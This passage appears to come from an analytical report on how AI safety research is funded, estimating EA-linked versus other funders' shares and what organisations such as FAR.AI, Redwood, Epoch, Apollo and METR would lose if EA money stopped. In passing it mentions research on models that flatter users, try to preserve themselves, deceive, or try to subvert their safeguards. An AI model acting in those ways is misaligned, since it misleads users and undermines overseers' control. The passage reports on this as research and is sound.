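In 2024 the non-EA programmes accounted for $33 million and Open Philanthropy's technical team for $46 million, so the non-EA share of the combined total was 42%. In 2025 the figures were $35 million and $157 million, and the share fell to 18%. Both percentages are too high, because they leave out the technical grants of every other EA-linked funder and include a few British projects that are closer to social science.

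Coefficient has not published a total for its technical grants in 2026, but its awards to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute come to about $240 million. Non-EA funders, leaving out Beckers and the OpenAI Foundation, expected to give $58 million, which is less than 20% of the combined amount. Including a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's expected money would raise the non-EA share to about a third. Counting Coefficient's other technical grants would lower both shares.

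Funding shares have shifted most for alignment research in the narrow sense, which means getting advanced AI to do what people intend. Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on alignment in 2024, which looks low beside the $46 million for technical safety. This is partly because Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million that year on benchmarks for what AI agents can do, which is testing rather than alignment.

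The $36 million for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project made up three-quarters of its combined total with that $12 million. Britain had not cut the project's funding in the meantime, but the project's share of its combined total with Resolution's grant is 25% counting only the guaranteed $108 million, and 18% if Resolution receives the full $160 million.

If ARIA's £37 million in funding for mathematics aimed at provable safety counts as alignment research, the British share of the combined total rises to between 35% and 44%. But that funding covers four years, and part of it goes to general computer science.

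## What would stop if effective-altruist funding stopped

If every EA-linked funder paid the grants it had already promised but made no new ones, AI companies would keep their safety teams and the British government would keep its AI Security Institute (AISI). Universities would continue their research on the risks of advanced AI, but do less of it. Most independent AI safety nonprofits and the programmes that train newcomers would probably run short of money within about three years.

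### Company teams and government institutes

AI companies pay their safety researchers out of revenue and investors' money, so the end of effective-altruist funding would not affect those salaries. Their teams can also do some of the checking that outsiders do. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in early summer 2025. Each used its own tests, for example of whether a model flatters users, tries to preserve itself or helps people misuse it. A competitor has some incentive to report faults, but either company could end the exchange at any time, and both have an interest in how strictly governments regulate them.

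The loss would affect company teams mainly through recruitment, because EA-linked donors paid to train many of the people they hire. There are also smaller links, such as research funding. In 2023, Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind Manifund, paid the safety nonprofit FAR.AI $400,100 for the computing and other costs of Ethan Perez's alignment research, according to Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a summary of US tax filings. Perez is one of the eight people who wrote Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise.

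AISI pays its researchers with public money, but EA-linked donors funded some of the tests and research they use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists two sets of test questions that evaluators use on new models before release: Cybench, for hacking, which Coefficient paid Percy Liang's group at Stanford to create, and LAB-Bench, for biology. Coefficient also paid for Redwood Research's early work on keeping control of a model that tries to subvert its safeguards, a subject AISI has since taken up. If this funding stopped, AISI could keep using the existing tests, but they would soon become too easy for new models.

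In one respect AISI might gain. Without Coefficient's money for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving and some of his colleagues might have stayed.

### University groups

Universities would still pay their professors if a donor withdrew, and researchers have more places to apply than they had in 2023. In March 2026 a fundraising officer at Ohio State University presented two private funders of AI research, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, to the faculty, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026). If Coefficient stopped funding, Schmidt Sciences, AISI, ARIA and the National Science Foundation would remain, though each would have more applicants.

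Some university research depends indirectly on EA-linked money. FAR.AI makes grants to academics out of $12 million it received from Open Philanthropy, according to its page *Grantmaking*. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any person. Anyone who looks up who funded the work will find FAR.AI, and has to check FAR.AI's own funding to find Open Philanthropy.

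The main effect would be on what professors study. A robotics group with a National Science Foundation grant would hardly be affected, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received $11 million from Open Philanthropy, would have to find a new donor for its central subject or shift towards whatever the remaining funders wanted.

### FAR.AI's $30 million

FAR.AI's funding looks well diversified. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it named five main supporters for 2025. Two were Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The others were Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that Coefficient also supports. FAR.AI did not say how much each gave.

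The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Of this, $719,000 was a matching pledge, which FAR.AI could collect only as other donors gave. SFF's matching rates vary. To claim the whole pledge, FAR.AI would have needed about $240,000 from other donors if SFF gave three dollars for each outside dollar, or about $1.4 million if SFF gave fifty cents.

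The AI Safety Fund paid for one FAR.AI project, under a call that allowed at most $600,000. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, holds one of Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowships, which average about $640,000. Coefficient's grant to FAR.AI is $28.7 million over three years, according to a secondary estimate that FAR.AI's announcement does not confirm.

| Funder | Estimated part | Share | Basis |
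|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $28.7 million | 93% | Secondary estimate |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.92 million | 3% | Recommended sum, including the matching pledge |
| Schmidt Sciences | $0.64 million | 2% | Average AI2050 fellowship |
| AI Safety Fund | $0.45 million | 1.5% | Average award in its second cohort |
| CSET | not published | not known | |

These parts add up to $30.7 million, which is consistent with "over $30 million", so that total probably includes little funding for CSET. By these estimates, funders outside effective altruism supplied less than 4% of the total.

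The result does not depend on the secondary figure. Suppose that Schmidt Sciences and CSET gave $1 million each, which is generous, that the AI Safety Fund paid its maximum, and that FAR.AI collected SFF's whole pledge. Coefficient's part would then be about:

$30 million − ($1 million + $1 million + $0.6 million + $0.9 million) = $26.5 million, or 88%

This could be wrong only if FAR.AI had another large donor and left it off the list.

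Tax filings identify only some of FAR.AI's original donors. Grantable lists 14 payers that gave it $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025, but 81% of that came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold accounts for donors who advise them where to send the money. The filings do not name those donors. A $14.4 million payment from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2025 is about half of Coefficient's $28.7 million grant, so it may be an instalment of that grant. The two clearest non-EA payers, the Packard Foundation and the John and Daria Barry Foundation, gave $400,000 between them, or 1.3% of the total.

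If spread over three years, Coefficient's grant would be worth about $9.6 million a year. The money from Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, about $1.1 million in all, would pay for fewer than three researchers for one year at $400,000 each, the low end of what a researcher costs an AI company. FAR.AI was planning to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

FAR.AI also couldn't replace the lost funding with consulting income. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of annual revenue, or $1 for every $9 from other sources. If its other income fell to $1.1 million, the limit would be about $120,000. FAR.AI could change the rule, but it adopted it to protect its independence. The limit also covers charities that act on behalf of developers, so it might restrict how much FAR.AI could accept from the OpenAI Foundation.

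### Redwood, Epoch, Apollo and METR

Redwood Research depends on Coefficient Giving for far larger sums. Coefficient reported in September 2026 that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, or at least $35 million a year. (Stan gave $36 million, which may be one year's money or an earlier award.) Redwood would need almost 80 project grants a year to replace this at the AI Safety Fund's average of about $450,000. The fund made 11 awards in its second round.

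Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, received a renewal of $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. That is at least 2.7 times its annual average over the previous four years. An organisation that gives its results away needs a funder who wants them to be public, and Coefficient argues that companies often have little commercial reason to produce reliable public data of this kind.

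Replacing these two grants would take about $58 million a year. Non-EA funders other than the OpenAI Foundation together expected to give $68 million to the whole field in 2026.

Neither organisation would have to close. Epoch was already widely used when it received less than $8.5 million a year from Coefficient, and both organisations could probably shrink to about their earlier size if they replaced a fraction of the money. But they would first cut the expansion that Coefficient encouraged and lay off the staff hired for it.

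Apollo Research has gone further in finding other income. AISI paid it to develop tests for deception. Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant in June 2023 and later $2,178,700 in general support (*Apollo Research General Support*). In December 2024, Apollo was still looking for funders who would commit at least $1 million a year, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

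Just over a year later, Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents. Customers could fund that work in place of donors, but Apollo still expects donors to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. The investors included Macroscopic, one of the EA-linked funders. If EA funders withdrew, Apollo would lose a backer as well as grants, which would push it towards work it can sell.

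METR is the best example of an organization that might continue without effective-altruist funding. It is funded by donations, and its page *About METR* lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several foundations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a forum thread about giving to METR, one reader took the Audacious grant as evidence that METR could raise money outside effective altruism, and concluded that individual EA donors might do more good elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only $548,000 for METR in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge.

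METR does not accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its donation page on Every.org. This protects its tests from a conflict of interest, but it also keeps METR from receiving much of the new wealth at Anthropic and OpenAI while the people who hold it work there. METR does accept free model access from the companies, which no donor could easily replace.

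An evaluator with an international reputation can survive without EA-linked money. Groups that criticise companies or propose laws have fewer options, because Schmidt Sciences excludes lobbying in some of its calls and the AI Safety Fund supports only technical work. In SFF's 2025 round, Jaan Tallinn was due to pay $371,000 to AI Lab Watch, which tracks how AI companies behave, and $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute. No newer programme is an obvious candidate to take over those grants. Jan Beckers's foundation is the most likely one, but it can give at most €17 million a year in total.

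### Training programmes

Coefficient helped start MATS and supports BlueDot Impact. BlueDot had taught more than 4,500 people by October 2025, including some who now work at AISI. These programmes have few obvious replacements, since the AI companies' own fellowships and residencies are short or mostly cover general AI research.

AI companies could afford to take over the funding of training, which is cheap by their standards. But each company has a reason to let others pay, since its graduates may go to a competitor. Company programmes would also train people for company jobs, and AISI and the nonprofits would have to compete to hire them.

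The damage would take time to appear. People MATS has already trained would keep their skills, so employers might not notice a shortage for a year or two. The loss of small grants would take even longer to notice. In August 2023, regrantors at Manifund (people it trusts to give away part of its money) awarded $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution. No one could have known in 2023 what the field would lose without that grant.

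### Which programmes had a second round

A recipient who loses an EA-linked grant needs a replacement that lasts, but only two of the six programmes in the table below have completed a second round of awards.

| Programme | Began | What followed the first awards | Usual grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | A second round, then a narrower purpose | One project, up to a year |
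| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | Nothing further | One project, or a year's student fellowship |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 2024 | ARIA cancelled the largest award and turned to secure software | One project; computing paid in eight-week cycles |
| AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024 | A different programme, the Alignment Project | One project, about a year |
| Schmidt Sciences' safety grants | February 2025 | A second round, then three calls with no announced winners by November 2026 | One project, one to three years in the latest calls |
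| AISI's Alignment Project | July 2025 | AISI planned a second round for 2026 but did not hold it | One project, up to two years |

Schmidt Sciences has the best record, because it ran two rounds and then offered larger grants. The other funders changed their plans quickly, sometimes for good reasons. ARIA had sound arguments for dropping an award that AI companies might have made pointless, but a nonprofit cannot rely on a funder that may change its mind in two conversations.

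EA-linked funders have failed too. The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 after nine years. Coefficient once closed a call for proposals because its staff had switched to looking for people to start new organisations, as one of them explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. But Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015 and SFF has made grants since 2019, so an organisation could reasonably expect either to still be making grants next year. The newer programmes are at most three years old, and some may last as long.

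### What a project grant leaves out

Non-EA funders have nearly always paid for projects rather than given general support. A project grant covers the researchers and computing for a stated piece of work, usually with something extra for overheads such as rent, accounting and managers. General support lets an organisation spend the money on whatever it needs.

Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year, $7 million of it on research and $3 million on everything else. It wins project grants for all its research from a funder that limits overheads to 10%, as Schmidt Sciences does. If the limit applies to research costs, the grants pay:

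$7 million + 10% of $7 million = $7.7 million

The nonprofit is $2.3 million short even though every project has funding. It could describe some managers as project staff, but not all of them. It also has to pay people between grants. Under AISI's terms, it would have to spend the money first and claim it back each month.

Universities can absorb these costs because student fees, public funding and other grants keep their buildings open. That is why the newer programmes suit universities much better than they suit nonprofits.

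SFF lists every grant in its 2025 announcement as general support, in some cases for one team inside a larger organization. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, also allowed general support. It offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with possible renewal. Even these terms are short for someone deciding whether to leave a permanent job, and Epoch's three years of funding are unusual.

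Project funders could fix much of this by paying full overheads or promising renewals to groups that deliver results. Beckers's foundation already supports organisations as well as individuals. Until the larger programmes do the same, their grants are most useful to nonprofits that have general support from someone else, usually an EA-linked donor.

### Where the people came from

The non-EA programmes may depend on EA-linked institutions for staff and advice, which are harder to trace than money. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner came to OpenAI's Fast Grants from the FTX Future Fund, Ajeya Cotra advised Schmidt Sciences, and Buck Shlegeris advised the Alignment Project.

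Nora Ammann, whom ARIA chose to direct Safeguarded AI, founded Principles of Intelligence. In 2025, SFF recommended just over $1 million for that organisation, which shows that an EA-linked donor valued it. Ammann had already joined ARIA by then, so the recommendation does not show who funded her earlier work.

If these institutions closed, AISI, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences would have fewer candidates who already understood the field. They would probably hire more people from university computer science and from the security industry. ARIA has already hired its chief executive from DARPA.

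A few names do not show how far the programmes rely on such people, and working in an EA-funded institution does not make someone a member of the movement. These links also depend on past spending. Cotra and Shlegeris would keep their knowledge if the funding were withdrawn, and the dependence would matter after some years, when the programmes needed successors.

The same reasoning applies to the nonprofits. If Redwood closed, companies would hire many of its researchers, AISI might hire a few, and others would go to universities. The field would lose less research than the lost budget suggests, but more of its independence, because companies can pay the most and an employee cannot easily publish an unwelcome finding about the employer's model.

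### Coefficient's case for other donors

Coefficient itself argues that the field should depend on it less. One of several reasons it gave in its October 2025 article is that Good Ventures will not fund some groups that Coefficient's staff would like to see supported, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. A policy group also benefits from donors who share its politics or come from its country, because lawmakers look at who pays for advice. A European organisation, for example, gains from having European funders.

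Many of Coefficient's strongest grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from other donors allows Good Ventures to give one more. Coefficient estimated that, for reasons like these, it could usually recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety.

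This estimate comes from an organisation that wants to advise those donors. But the argument goes against its interest in one respect, because Coefficient was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for technical research while Coefficient's own grants lagged.

If Coefficient closed, the more than 20 individual donors it advised on AI safety would keep their money but lose the staff who find and investigate grants for them. The two independent advisers that Coefficient praised, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview Philanthropy, are also EA-linked. Manifund counted 70 full-time staff at Coefficient in the summer of 2026, and two each at Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation. Even with plenty of money, a non-EA donor with only two staff would struggle to take over hundreds of grantees.

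### Would other donors step in?

EA-linked funders' current share of funding may exaggerate how much the field needs their money. A foundation considering a grant to Redwood can see that Coefficient already funds it, and may decide that its own money would do more good elsewhere. Economists call this crowding out. If Coefficient stopped giving, that foundation might give instead, so the field would lose less than Coefficient's full share.

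How much less depends on the fraction of the lost money that others would replace, r:

loss = withdrawn money × (1 − r)

FAR.AI gets about $9.6 million a year from Coefficient. If that funding stopped, FAR.AI would lose $8.6 million a year with a tenth of the money replaced by other funders, and $4.8 million with half replaced. Nobody has measured what share other funders would replace in AI safety, but a few past events give some idea.

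After the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) yearly total rose from $16 million to $33 million, an increase equal to about half of what the FTX fund had given to AI safety. These totals include grants to other causes, and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, might have given more anyway. More importantly, Tallinn is an EA-linked donor, so his funding would also stop if effective-altruist funding did.

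The Center for AI Safety also survived after Open Philanthropy gave it an exit grant in 2023. SFF recommended $289,000 for the center in 2025 and another $772,000 for its political sister organisation. The center's other donors are less clear, so its survival shows that an organisation can outlive a major grant, but not who would replace EA-linked money in general. Apollo's turn to investors suggests that groups look harder for other income when grants are scarce, and a generous grant may remove the reason to look.

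However, there is little sign that many donors are waiting for Coefficient to leave. Funders outside effective altruism gave only about $33 million in 2024, when Coefficient gave a sixth of what it expected to give in 2026, and they have roughly doubled their giving since. If Coefficient were strongly crowding them out, they might have given less as it grew. This is weak evidence, because AI also became much more prominent in those years and may have attracted money that would otherwise have stayed away. Foundations do have the means to give more, since climate philanthropy received an estimated $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times Coefficient's estimate for AI safety in 2024.

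Some new donors may prefer organisations that others have built. Four of the AI Safety Fund's 11 second-round projects went to FAR.AI, Apollo, SecureBio and FutureHouse. The first three have had EA-linked support, and the fund could judge their work because someone had paid for it earlier. AISI also preferred people with a research record, and OpenAI's Fast Grants, which sought newcomers, have ended. If no one pays for a new group's first year, later funders will have fewer good groups to choose from.

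Coefficient can also make it harder for others to hire, because when its grantees raise salaries, AISI and academic groups have to pay more for the same person. Without Coefficient, salaries outside the companies would probably fall, so the £27 million behind the Alignment Project would buy more research.

The speed of a withdrawal would matter as much as its size. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund each took more than six months to announce their grantees. Redwood has two years of promised funding and Epoch has three, which would give them time to look for other donors. A small group near the end of a one-year grant would have to lay off its staff before it heard back about a new application.
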